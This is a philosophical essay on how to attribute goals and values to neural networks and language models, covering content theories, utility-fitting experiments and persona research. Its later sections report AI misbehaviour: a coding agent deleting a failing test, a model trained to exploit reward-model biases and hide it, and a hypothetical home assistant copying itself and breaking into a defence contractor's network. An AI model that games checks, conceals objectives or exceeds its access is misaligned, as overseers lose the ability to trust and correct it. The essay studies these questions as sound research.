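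We can run a small network on every input, which tells us more than its past behavior does and settles which function it computes. But Kripke's problem returns when we allow for mistakes. Suppose a network follows the coin on 19 of the corridor's 20 inputs, but goes right when the agent is in cell 2 and the coin is in cell 1. Its outputs are consistent with seeking the coin and making one mistake, but also with flawlessly pursuing a goal that has an exception for that case.

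Fodor's disjunction problem also concerns how a representation can be wrong. On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If foxes sometimes cause her cat-thoughts, the theory implies that those thoughts mean "cat or small fox", so she made no mistake. The standard example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. The brain state that causes this might represent flies, food or small dark moving things. Fodor asks us to suppose that all the small dark moving things in the frog's pond are flies. Snapping at flies was then exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things, just as heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end were equally rewarding in training.

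### The interpretation that makes the most sense

Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett held, in different ways, that to have certain beliefs and desires is to be correctly interpretable as having them. *Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) sets out a version based on Lewis, in which the correct interpretation of a person assigns the beliefs and desires that make their choices rational, including all the choices they would make given any evidence they might receive. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein) points out that, on this view, what goes on inside the person is not directly relevant.

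Programs A and C would therefore have the same goal, the coin, because they make the same choice on every input. Program D, which searches for the move away from the coin and then reverses it, would have that goal too. Wanting the coin makes sense of all 20 of D's moves, which would all be blunders if D wanted to avoid the coin. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone does not reveal how rational an agent is. Interpretationists can answer that being largely rational is part of having a goal.

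It is less clear whether program B has a goal. A desire to reach the right-hand end would make its moves rational, but "it always goes right" predicts them just as well without mentioning a desire. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description than a full list of the data, even if that description contains some errors. "Toward the coin" is a shorter description of A's moves because it replaces a list of 20 commands. Attributing a goal to B gives no shorter description than "it always goes right."

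Two patterns can fit an agent's behavior equally well. Suppose an agent is tested on 20 inputs, ten with a coin to its right and ten with the coin to its left. It goes right on all of the first ten and left on five of the others. "It seeks the coin" predicts 15 of the 20 moves, and so does "it seeks the right-hand end", though they fail on different inputs. Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact that decides between the interpretations in such cases. An account with two drives might predict more moves than either if the five inputs on which the agent goes left have something in common. If they don't, even knowing everything the agent does would give us no reason to prefer one goal.

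Williams develops a more general kind of tie from a brief argument by Lewis. Karl sees banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end to send them flying toward him. The ordinary explanation is that he wants to be rich and thinks he lives in a normal world. On the rival explanation, he thinks that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and he wants to be rich in a world like that. To see why no choice of Karl's could decide between these, we group together possible worlds that differ in nothing he could perceive or do. If *c* is such a group, its value to him is

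*V*(*c*) = Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *P*(*w* | *c*) *V*(*w*),

where *w* ranges over the worlds in the group. Suppose a group contains a normal world with probability 0.9 and value 10, and a bubble world with probability 0.1 and value 0. Its value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. If we swap both the probabilities and the values of the two worlds, the value is still 9. Karl's choices depend only on the probability and value of each group, so they all stay the same, whatever he learns.

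Williams thinks such a tie would make it indeterminate what Karl believes and wants. He finds some indeterminacy in people's attitudes plausible, but this much indeterminacy would mean there is no fact about whether anyone thinks about distant stars. The calculation depends on a particular theory of rational choice. Lewis's original argument fails on the theory Lewis held, though Williams suggests ways to extend the argument.

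The bubble puzzle creates little indeterminacy in the corridor case. Two agents that both want the coin would move identically even if one believed the corridor was part of a building and the other believed nothing existed outside it, so there may be no fact about what the agent thinks lies beyond the corridor. But the agent can perceive where the coin is and can walk toward it or away from it. Possibilities that differ in whether it reaches the coin therefore belong to different groups, so the swap cannot turn a desire for the coin into a desire for the right-hand end.

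### Natural properties

Lewis's remedy was to add a constraint. Some properties mark real similarities between things, and others are artificial constructions. He called the first kind natural, and held that, other things being equal, an interpretation is better if it ascribes thoughts about natural properties. This favours plus over quus, and "seeks the coin, with one mistake" over a goal with an exception for cells 2 and 1. It doesn't help choose between the coin and the right-hand end, which are about equally natural, and it doesn't separate A from C.

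In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams (2021) tries to derive from rationality the constraint that naturalness places on what somebody thinks. On his theory, the correct interpretation of an agent makes her as rational as possible, and being rational includes responding well to evidence. In *Reply to Critics* (2021), he argues that gerrymandered properties cannot figure in genuine explanations. Interpreting an agent as using them to explain what she sees therefore makes her worse at responding to evidence than interpreting her as thinking about ordinary properties.

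Dickie, one of Williams's critics, describes a world in which Sally sees red balls turn upward and concludes that red balls always do, when in fact a demon is hitting them on a whim. The balls' colour doesn't explain their movement, so it is unclear why thinking about red should make Sally more rational than thinking about some contrived substitute. Williams replies that an explanation can be good given her evidence even if it is false. A rule about red balls is simple, predicts what she has seen and uses the right sort of property. Training environments are a little like the demon's world, since the coin may be at the right-hand end only because an engineer put it there.

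The reply offers less support for naturalness in machines, because Williams ties the preference for natural properties to facts about how people think and what is rational for them. He says similar predictions about an alien mind would require an account of its psychology and rationality, which nobody has. A neural network may be alien in this sense. If it learns to tell textures apart more easily than shapes, a goal that looks gerrymandered to us might be simple for the network. Researchers could look for evidence of this by measuring which distinctions the network learns fastest and how it extends them to new cases. Without such evidence, we could use the constraint only to identify which goals people find natural.

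### What training selected

According to teleological theories, the content of a state depends on functions that come from history. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive and reproduce, and it keeps this function even when it fails. A state can therefore misrepresent, much as a heart can malfunction. Many defenders of these theories allow learning as well as evolution to create functions. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a network qualifies, because it keeps the weights that reduce error. They see no reason why it should matter to content that mutations are random and changes during training are not.

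The frog is a difficult case for these theories because selection favoured its brain state for several connected reasons. Bergman, following Karen Neander, arranges them in a chain. The frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to find food. We can make a similar chain for an agent that heads right. In training, going right took it to the right-hand end, which took it to the coin, which brought reward. Each step helps explain why training kept the tendency to go right.

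Ruth Millikan says that the frog's state represents food, because food is what the rest of the organism needs in order to benefit from the state. Neander says that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system can detect those features but does not respond to nutritional value, and so cannot have been selected for doing so. Both views face objections. A male hoverfly benefits from chasing a female only if she is fertile and survives to lay eggs, so Millikan's reasoning seems to imply that his perception represents all of this. Neander's reasoning seems to imply that the frog's state represents the pattern of light on the retina rather than the moving object. Millikan replies that a state can represent a condition only if the animal can detect it. Neander replies that the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not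 the other way round. Critics have challenged both replies.

These theorists mostly discuss what a state reports, whereas a goal is what a state directs an agent to bring about, but the two approaches extend to goals fairly easily. A and B earned the same reward in training, so the record of rewards cannot favour one program over the other, but it may still establish what each was selected for. The reward function checks whether the agent has reached the coin, and reaching the right-hand end earned reward only because the coin was there. On Millikan's approach, A and B therefore both aim at the coin, and B is bad at reaching it in new situations. On Neander's approach, A aims at the coin because it responds to the coin, and B has no content because it responds to nothing. The approaches also seem to disagree about the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. Millikan's approach implies that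 they had the intended goal, the coin, and failed to reach it, while Neander's implies that their goal was the end of the level, if that is what they were responding to.

Nicholas Shea's theory places stricter conditions on mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shea requires that a system produce an outcome in response to a range of inputs, that selection or learning has stabilized this outcome, and that the system's internal parts bear useful relations to the environment, such as carrying information about it. A's calculated distances carry information about the corridor, but no part of B carries information about anything in it. But training stabilized reaching the coin and reaching the end together, so Shea's conditions alone do not seem to determine which of the two outcomes is the goal.

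Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks which kinds of learning produce goals at all. In supervised learning, the system receives the correct output for each input, and its outputs have no effect on the next input. An image classifier trained in this way has a function, but in Butlin's view it has no goal. Reinforcement learning is different because the system has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get reward later. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow action *a* in state *s*. After each step it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

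*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, and *a*′ is the action with the highest estimate in the new state *s*′.

Suppose all the estimates in the corridor start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment removes the whole error. When the agent first steps from cell 4 onto the coin, the estimate for that move rises to 1. The next time it steps from cell 3 to cell 4, it gets no reward, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the estimate for that move rises to 0.9. The agent learns to go right in cell 3 because of where the move leads. Butlin holds that a system is an agent with goals only if it has learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process sensitive to such consequences.

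On Butlin's account, a network that learned A's policy by reinforcement has a goal, but an engineer's handwritten version of A has none because it never learned anything. C's entries are copies of A's outputs, and Butlin says explicitly that a system trained to mimic an agent's moves is not an agent, even if the two behave identically. B has no goal because it does not respond to its inputs. The CoinRun agents do have goals, since they had to get past obstacles.

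On this account, these agents' only goal is to get more reward. An agent that learned to seek the coin and one that learned to seek the end would both have that goal, so the account cannot distinguish between them. Butlin can fairly reply that he wants to separate agents from other systems and isn't trying to say what an agent has in mind when it acts. Still, anyone who wants to know which goal a network has learned will need another theory.

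History also seems irrelevant in some cases. Philosophers use the example of Swampman, an exact copy of a living person that comes into existence by chance. On most teleological theories, Swampman has no thoughts at first because he has no history of selection. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls this result "arguably bad". The problem is more practical for networks, because people can copy weights exactly. Two identical networks might both head for the right-hand end, one trained with a reward for the coin and the other with a reward for the end. They would always behave alike, yet on Millikan's approach they would have different goals.

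Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent when he first appears. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) softens this by adopting Shea's view that a system's states can acquire content once it starts to learn from feedback. The best defence of appealing to history may be that history sets a standard of success. An engineer needs to know about a network's training to judge whether it does what it was trained to do, but not to predict where it will go next.

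### The role of a state inside the network

Causal-role theories identify a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, as Putnam's machine tables did. On such a theory, wanting the coin might be a state that combines with information about where the coin is to produce movement toward it. A has states that fill such a role, since it works out two distances and compares them. C goes straight from input to answer, and B ignores the input, so neither has the structure the theory requires.

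Williams agrees about lookup tables. He imagines a creature that acts like Sally and even has her conscious experiences, but runs on a massive lookup table. He calls it "as dumb as a toaster" and denies that it has her rich beliefs and desires, so his own theory is not purely behavioural. He first uses functions to say what perceptions and intended movements represent, then interprets the states between them in the way that makes the agent most rational.

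Williams originally required a believer to have a separate inner state for each belief. Another critic, Pautz, objects that Sally could have a twin with the same experiences and conduct whose head contains a connectionist network, the kind of system from which modern neural networks descend. It seems wrong to deny that the twin has beliefs just because the network does not store them one by one. Williams concedes that at least some such twins would have beliefs, and he relaxes the requirement. This helps the theory apply to trained networks, but it also makes it harder to say how much inner structure distinguishes a believer from a table.

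Malfunction is another problem. Suppose the part of A that compares distances gets stuck on "right". If a state's role consists of the effects it actually tends to have, the damaged network no longer seeks the coin, so it is not failing at anything. Lewis's solution was to use the role such states normally have. That is reasonable for people, who belong to a species with a typical psychology. For a single trained network, "normally" would have to mean what similar networks do or what training selected, so the theory would depend on a rival theory.

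Causal role also doesn't easily separate A from D, because both programs can match the same chain of causes under different labels. One answer is to include causes and effects outside the network in a state's role. If a state reliably turns the wheels left, then "left" is a better label for it than "right". D's defenders could insist that the state records a rejected move which a later step reverses, but if both programs match the same network states, only their choice of label does the reversing. Interpretationism gives another reason to prefer A, which is that A makes the agent's search useful.

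### Accepting several goals

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for one correct content. Bergman accepts that the frog's state is indeterminate between flies, food and small dark moving things, and argues that this is no worse than vagueness. Nobody can say exactly how little hair makes a man bald, but the word doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair. Similarly, nobody thinks the frog's state represents passing helicopters. The candidate contents all come from a limited range, unlike the candidate rules in Kripke's puzzle, which have no such limit.

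Bergman's main evidence is that experts disagree about what a correct theory should say about the frog, as well as about which theory is correct. He thinks the best explanation is that there is no single right answer. One could object that people also disagree about questions that have answers. Marc Artiga, for instance, says in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that existing accounts fail to solve the problem, but he proposes a new one that he thinks succeeds. Bergman can reply that we lose nothing by accepting indeterminacy, because what triggers the frog's state and what made it useful are both real, and we can call each of them a content.

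The reply works less well for goals, because different goals can call for different actions. Suppose a network trained to reach the coin heads for the right-hand end. A pluralist can say that "the end" explains where it goes and "the coin" explains why training kept the habit. Both explanations can be true, but only the first predicts where the network will go if somebody moves the coin. A pluralist can therefore treat one goal as a better explanation than another once we have said what we want to explain.

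Rajcic and Søgaard go further, arguing that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. For them, goal-directedness depends on how well a framework fits a system, but that fit can be objective. Whether a key fits a lock, for example, depends on both the key and the lock, but not on anyone's opinion. Their stronger point is that something has to determine which framework to use, and our purposes often do. Someone repairing a robot may want a different description of its goal than someone deciding whether to trust it.

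The theories can be compared by what they say about each program, supposing that the coin was the source of reward.

| Theory | A | B | C | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation of behaviour alone | coin | right-hand end or no goal | coin | ties between interpretations |
| Williams | coin | probably no goal | no rich desires | what is rational for a network |
| Millikan's approach | coin | coin | coin, if trained | how much detail the goal includes |
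| Neander's approach | coin | no content | coin, if trained | whether to count nearer causes |
| Butlin | reward, if trained | no goal | no goal | anything finer than reward |
| Causal role | coin | no goal | no goal | which mappings count |

Most of the disagreement is about whether B and C have goals at all. On every theory that gives A a goal more specific than reward, that goal is the coin. Causal-role theories make the goal determinate once we have settled which mappings count, and interpretationism makes it determinate when no other interpretation is equally good. Teleological theories make it determinate only up to a certain level of specificity, because a chain of reasons for selection has no obvious stopping point. For Rajcic and Søgaard, and in part for Dennett, the goal is relative to what an interpreter wants to predict.

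### Whether human goals fare better

Quine and Kripke were writing about people, so if their arguments show that no network has a determinate goal, they also show that nobody has ever meant "plus" or wanted a rabbit. Anyone who finds that incredible has reason to think that something determines what people mean and want. The question is then whether networks have it too.

Some human goals seem indeterminate. A man who drives across town to a bakery every Saturday may want the bread, the outing or a chat with the baker, and there may be no fact about how much each matters to him until the bakery closes and he has to choose. But he does not go there to avoid bread. His goal is unsettled only within a range, which is the kind of indeterminacy Bergman defends.

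Bergman argues that human beliefs and desires are more determinate than the frog's state because people use them in inference. In the corridor, for example, a person who wants the coin will lose interest on learning that it is fake, look elsewhere on hearing that somebody has moved it, and perhaps pay a friend to fetch it. A person who wants to be at the right-hand end will do none of these things. Each additional belief can create another situation in which the two goals lead to different behavior, so an interpreter who mistakes one goal for the other has to explain away more of what the person does. The five-cell agent has no such beliefs. A more capable network might, and how closely it resembles a person in this respect depends on the network.

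People also have desires that a simple teleological theory cannot explain. Williams gives the example of Harry, who wants world peace but will never bring it about, even though nothing in him is malfunctioning. The content of his desire depends on how it fits with the rest of his thoughts. Reward helps shape human habits, but few people would say that reward is all they want. This is a good reason not to treat Butlin's account as a complete list of a trained agent's goals.

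The standards we use to interpret people are less reliable for networks. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people rely on shared assumptions when they judge what others want. Between people these assumptions are usually safe, because we have a common biology and grow up among other people, and they rule out most strange interpretations before we think of them. With a network we have to find out which assumptions hold, and an interpretation that seems obviously right to us may owe more to our psychology than to the network's.

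## Attributing values to language models

Language models can answer when we ask which of two outcomes they prefer and why. Asking seems to be an easier way to learn a network's goals, but we first have to work out whose preferences the answers express, because the same model will produce the preferences of a pirate or a tax inspector on request.

### Weights, characters and conversations

A language model's weights determine how probable each next word is, given the text so far. A program picks a probable word, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the weights to predict a vast amount of human writing, then train them further until the model writes like a helpful assistant. After release, the weights usually stay the same while many people use the model in separate conversations.

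A goal could belong to the weights, to the assistant character or to a single conversation. If it belongs to the weights, it should influence whatever the model writes, in any role. If it belongs to the assistant, it should show up in ordinary use but may disappear when the model plays another character, such as a pirate. If it belongs to a conversation, like the goal of winning a particular game of chess, it may last only as long as that conversation. Similarly, Goldstein and Levinstein think questions about representation mainly concern the language model, while questions about dispositions to act mainly concern the chatbot built on it.

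This is a different kind of plurality from multiple computation. Suppose the corridor network has an extra input, a switch, and walks to the coin when the switch is up and away from it when the switch is down. We can't say what the network's goal is until we know how the switch is set, but once we know, the question is no harder than it was before. Shagrir's gate, by contrast, computes AND and OR on the same voltages at the same moment, so more detail about the situation wouldn't single out one of them. Both kinds of plurality can occur together. With the switch up, the network may still match both program A and program D, which reverses the result of its search.

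*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots as playing characters. One of its examples is the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot of that time could answer the questions without having settled on an object. If the user regenerated its final reply, it might name a different object that also fitted all its earlier answers. A character's motives can be open in the same way, as when a polite stranger in an unfinished story could turn out to be honest or a swindler. We can't tell from the text alone whether the network has already settled on one of these, but its internal activity might show this. A model that reasons in writing can also note down its object before the game starts.

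Later work has looked for characters inside the network. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions of activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and made a model more or less sycophantic by changing its activity along the corresponding direction. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default assistant to another such direction and describes the model's position along it as "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting can push the model away from the assistant end, and the model also drifts away from it in some ordinary conversations.

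In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from human writing, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, people who use a chatbot are dealing with something like a character in a story, so it is natural to attribute any values they find to the assistant. The model could still have goals that no character has, just as an actor playing Macbeth may want applause without wanting the king dead. The forum version of *The Persona Selection Model* lists as an open question whether more reinforcement learning will produce agency that doesn't belong to any persona.

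Whether we attribute goals to the model or to a single session affects how we explain inconsistency. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, since a small change in a question can greatly change the model's behaviour. They suggest two replies. Each session may produce a separate agent, so that the agent playing chess today has no interest in the poetry another agent wrote yesterday. Alternatively, the model may have a stable goal across all sessions, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

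The second reply resembles giving the corridor network the single goal of doing what the switch indicates. Pleasing the user is an informative goal only if we can say in advance what would please them. If whatever the model does counts as pleasing somebody, the goal is as uninformative as a constant reward. Refusals are a problem for a stricter reading, because a model that refuses a request has usually not pleased the person who made it.

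The law may also need to identify what has a particular goal, because a penalty deters only if it falls on something that has the goal behind the behaviour. *How to Count AIs* gives the hypothetical example of a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself and works with other companies' models to speed up an internet connection. Together they break into a defence contractor's network. No model, running copy or conversation thread reliably matches one set of goals, since several copies may share a goal and one group may contain rivals. The paper proposes creating a stable bearer of goals by letting AI systems run legal corporations that own the resources they need. The systems in charge would then have a reason to share control only with others that have the same goals.

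### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case that language models have coherent values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between two at a time by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, to estimate the probability that a model would prefer one outcome to the other.

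They then fitted a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Because the answers varied, they gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities with mean μ and variance σ<sup>2</sup>. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ<sup>2</sup>(*x*) + σ<sup>2</sup>(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below *z*. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* in 84 per cent of trials. A close fit between these probabilities and the real choices indicates that one ranking lies behind them.

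The fit was better for larger models. Another sign of coherence is the absence of cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. If preferences were random, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Linear probes could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, which shows that the information is present but not that choices depend on it.

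Some of the values were disturbing. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

for each country. From these curves they calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The same model may deny such a preference if someone asks it directly. But the calculation magnifies small errors. If two countries have the same *a*, the rate of exchange is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. A rate of ten to one then corresponds to a difference of 2.3*a*, and an error of 0.7*a* in that difference would double or halve the rate. The direction of the bias is therefore easier to establish than its size.

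Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models. Their method measures the preferences of whichever character is answering, so we need to ask whose values these are. To compare models with politicians, they had one model, Llama 3.3, simulate the preferences of over 30 politicians and party averages, and fitted utilities to those answers. One set of weights thus yielded many utility functions. In the main experiment, the character answering was presumably the default assistant. The larger models' utilities also resembled one another, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training data.

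### When the question changes

A forced choice can make a preference look firmer than it is. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When asked what they preferred, the models gave one of these two answers in 48.2 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The complete ranking in a forced-choice experiment therefore results partly from forbidding other answers. The models may still have had preferences. Someone asked whether she would rather live in a city or a village might say that it depends, but choose consistently once she knew the rent.

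Framing also changes the preferences themselves. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide a sum of money between themselves and someone else. Most models favoured equal shares, and their estimated aversion to inequality was stronger than experiments usually find in people. When the researchers hid the task's social context, the models shifted toward taking the larger payoff. Adding suitable vectors to the models' internal activity had a similar effect. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found significant limitations in surveys of models' cultural values. They questioned whether the measured values belong to the model or come from the survey's design, and whether a model's views on a few issues predict its views on others.

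A model can be sensitive to framing and still have coherent values, just as a person can coherently follow a rule of sharing more with friends than with strangers. A stronger test changes an outcome in a way that should make it better and checks whether the model becomes more likely to choose it. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) did this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 "value ladders". Each ladder had one of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes as its middle rung, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. Each model made 20 forced choices for each pairing of a rung with one of 30 fixed statements. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each rung of one ladder over one statement. A curve passed if it never went down as the outcome improved.

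| Model | Curves that passed, without reasoning | Curves that passed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest of the three models was not the most coherent, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues' results would suggest. If a model chooses *A* over *B* but *B* over an improved *A*, and agrees that the improved *A* is better than *A*, then no fixed ranking can fit its preferences.

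The test is strict, however, because one small dip in a curve's six steps is enough to fail it. If each step independently had a 95 per cent chance of not going down, only 74 per cent of curves would pass, about as many as for the Mini model with reasoning. The test is lenient in another way, because a model that rejects all seven versions every time produces a flat curve, which passes. The ladders also depend on other models' judgement. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote them, people checked them, and GPT-5.5 removed those whose order it didn't endorse. The tested model may rank the versions differently.

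These results are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' low rate of cycles. A ranking can fit most choices among 500 very different outcomes and still be unreliable when the outcomes are variations on one theme. The effect of reasoning is harder to interpret, because it may help a model apply values it already has or lead it to construct a consistent position for the occasion. The weights are the same with reasoning on or off, so any claim about how coherent a model is needs to specify the reasoning setting.

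### Preferences without extra effort

People show what they want through their effort as well as their choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do too. They fitted utilities for seven models, and the resulting rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then told the models to write entries for a competition in which winning would fund a particular outcome. One prompt asked for an essay on replacing street parking with bike lanes and promised to save 60 giant pandas if the essay won. Other tasks included writing abstracts for grant proposals and translating from Chinese. Three other models judged the entries in pairs without being told what was at stake.

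Work for a highly preferred outcome beat work for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect better work, since telling the models to make every effort produced a win rate of 76.8 per cent, and calling the writer "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced one of 61.2 per cent. When success would fund something plainly harmful, such as research on bioweapons, the models did worse than when no outcome was at stake, winning 40.5 per cent of comparisons.

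The companion post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* addresses the objection that the models knew the competition was fictional. It answers that the harmful outcomes did have an effect, though they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning seldom showed any suspicion. It argues that we should assume these models have no desires until there is evidence that they do.

That goes further than the experiment supports. A conscientious surgeon operates equally well on patients she likes and patients she dislikes, so her equal performance doesn't show that she has no preferences among them. Developers train assistants to do good work whatever its purpose, so an assistant with real preferences might behave in the same way. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier results by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and some of their refusals,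 but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The fitted preferences therefore seem to guide some choices and recommendations without making the models try harder. The ranking alone is not enough evidence that a model will secretly work toward an outcome it ranks highly.

### Beliefs and desires in an interpreter's hands

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider whether we need to credit these models with desires. They use the term "bibliotechnism" for the view that a language model, like a library or a photocopier, transmits what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. They defend this view against the objection that models write new sentences, since a new sentence can inherit its meaning from old words and familiar patterns. New names are harder to explain this way. A model asked to invent a name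 for a historical figure may call Robespierre "Marion Starlight". Nobody had used that name for him, so its reference can't be inherited. A standard theory holds that introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone. We must therefore credit the model with an intention, change the theory, or deny that the name refers to anybody.

Interpretationism makes it easy to credit models with intentions, because it requires only that beliefs and desires explain their behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald judge such explanations by how accurate they are, how many situations they cover and how easily one can derive predictions from them. "The apple wants to fall" is a poor explanation because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. By contrast, if we tell a chatbot that Lu is a professor of French history, the hypothesis that it believes this predicts that it will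 describe Lu as teaching students and reading French. Nobody could derive those predictions by hand from billions of weights. If the chatbot's further answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, the hypothesis would lose its value. Findings like those of Ajavi and colleagues are therefore directly relevant to the interpretationist case for attributing desires to models.

The argument about names supports at most a modest conclusion. An intention to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight" may last for only one conversation, and it is not evidence of what the model wants in the next. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) also takes an interpretationist approach. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about desires than about representations. They find it natural to say that a coding agent wants to satisfy the user's request, since it makes a plan, tests its work and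 tries again when something fails. But the user supplied the goal, many agents keep no memory between sessions, and their behaviour reflects several kinds of training and instruction at once, so they may have a patchwork of dispositions instead of one ordered set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention, but do not pursue, the possibility that models differ so much from other minds that there is no determinate fact about how our concepts apply to them.

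An interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test. It may know that the test was sound but want the remaining tests to pass even if the code is broken. Or it may want working code and believe that the test was faulty. To distinguish these explanations, we could tell the agent that the test is sound and see whether it still deletes it. But a language model may also take this message as a cue to play a careful engineer, or a careless one, which would change the character whose motives we were trying to discover. Conversation alone provides little evidence, because the model's statements are also its only actions. Agents that edit files or spend money provide better evidence,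 because what they do can contradict what they say.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They warn against reading human traits into other agents, relying on anecdotes and working without a clear theory. One of the apes, a chimpanzee named Nim, seemed to produce sentences in sign language, but when his trainer, Herbert Terrace, reviewed the video recordings, he found that Nim often repeated signs his teachers had just made. A striking transcript from a language model may likewise show a motive that the prompt had already suggested. Researchers can check for this more easily than Terrace could, because they can rerun the same situation many times without the suggestion.

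### A model with a planted objective

A method for finding a model's goals would be easier to assess on a model whose goal we already knew. Samuel Marks and a larger team at Anthropic tried to create such a model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents describing 52 odd biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One such bias was favouring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit many of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases that the researchers had left out of this training, so it had learned more than the specific habits they rewarded.

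Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The researchers also found that they could get information by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. Training had taught the model to conceal the objective when it wrote as the assistant, but the objective could still come out when it wrote as the user, so the concealment, at least, was specific to the assistant character.

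The known answer in this experiment consists of the training record, the researchers' intentions and the behaviour they checked afterwards, none of which directly measures the model's goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes a similar point about beliefs. Training on invented documents only sometimes implants the intended belief, and researchers have to check whether it worked using the same methods they would use on any other model.

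At least three descriptions fit the planted objective. The model may want high scores from reward models, it may have a general habit of doing whatever the documents associate with high scores, or it may be playing the sort of AI system that the documents led it to expect. Telling the model that a new reward model penalizes chocolate would help separate the first two, since a model that wants high scores should leave the chocolate out. This test would be less useful for separating the first from the third, because a character who wants high scores would leave it out too. To tell those apart, we would have to see whether the model still pursues high scores when it writes as a different character.

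The teams were counted as successful because they identified the goal the researchers had tried to train into the model. If training had instilled a slightly different goal, a team that described that goal correctly might have been marked wrong. The audit is therefore good evidence that investigators can discover an unusual objective from a model's training and its effects on behaviour, but it can't show that only one description of the objective is correct.

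## What claims about inner alignment and goal misgeneralization require

In the audit, researchers gave the model its odd objective on purpose. The best-known evidence that training can produce a wrong goal by accident comes from much simpler systems, such as the game-playing agents that ran past a coin.

### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. When Langosco and colleagues trained their agents, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they later put it in a random accessible place, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin.

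An agent like this still collects many coins, because they often lie in its path. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* describes a replication with 100,000 training levels. The trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at surviving monsters and lava. It didn't seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right, past the coin. Someone who saw only the success rate might have concluded that the agent was trying to get the coin.

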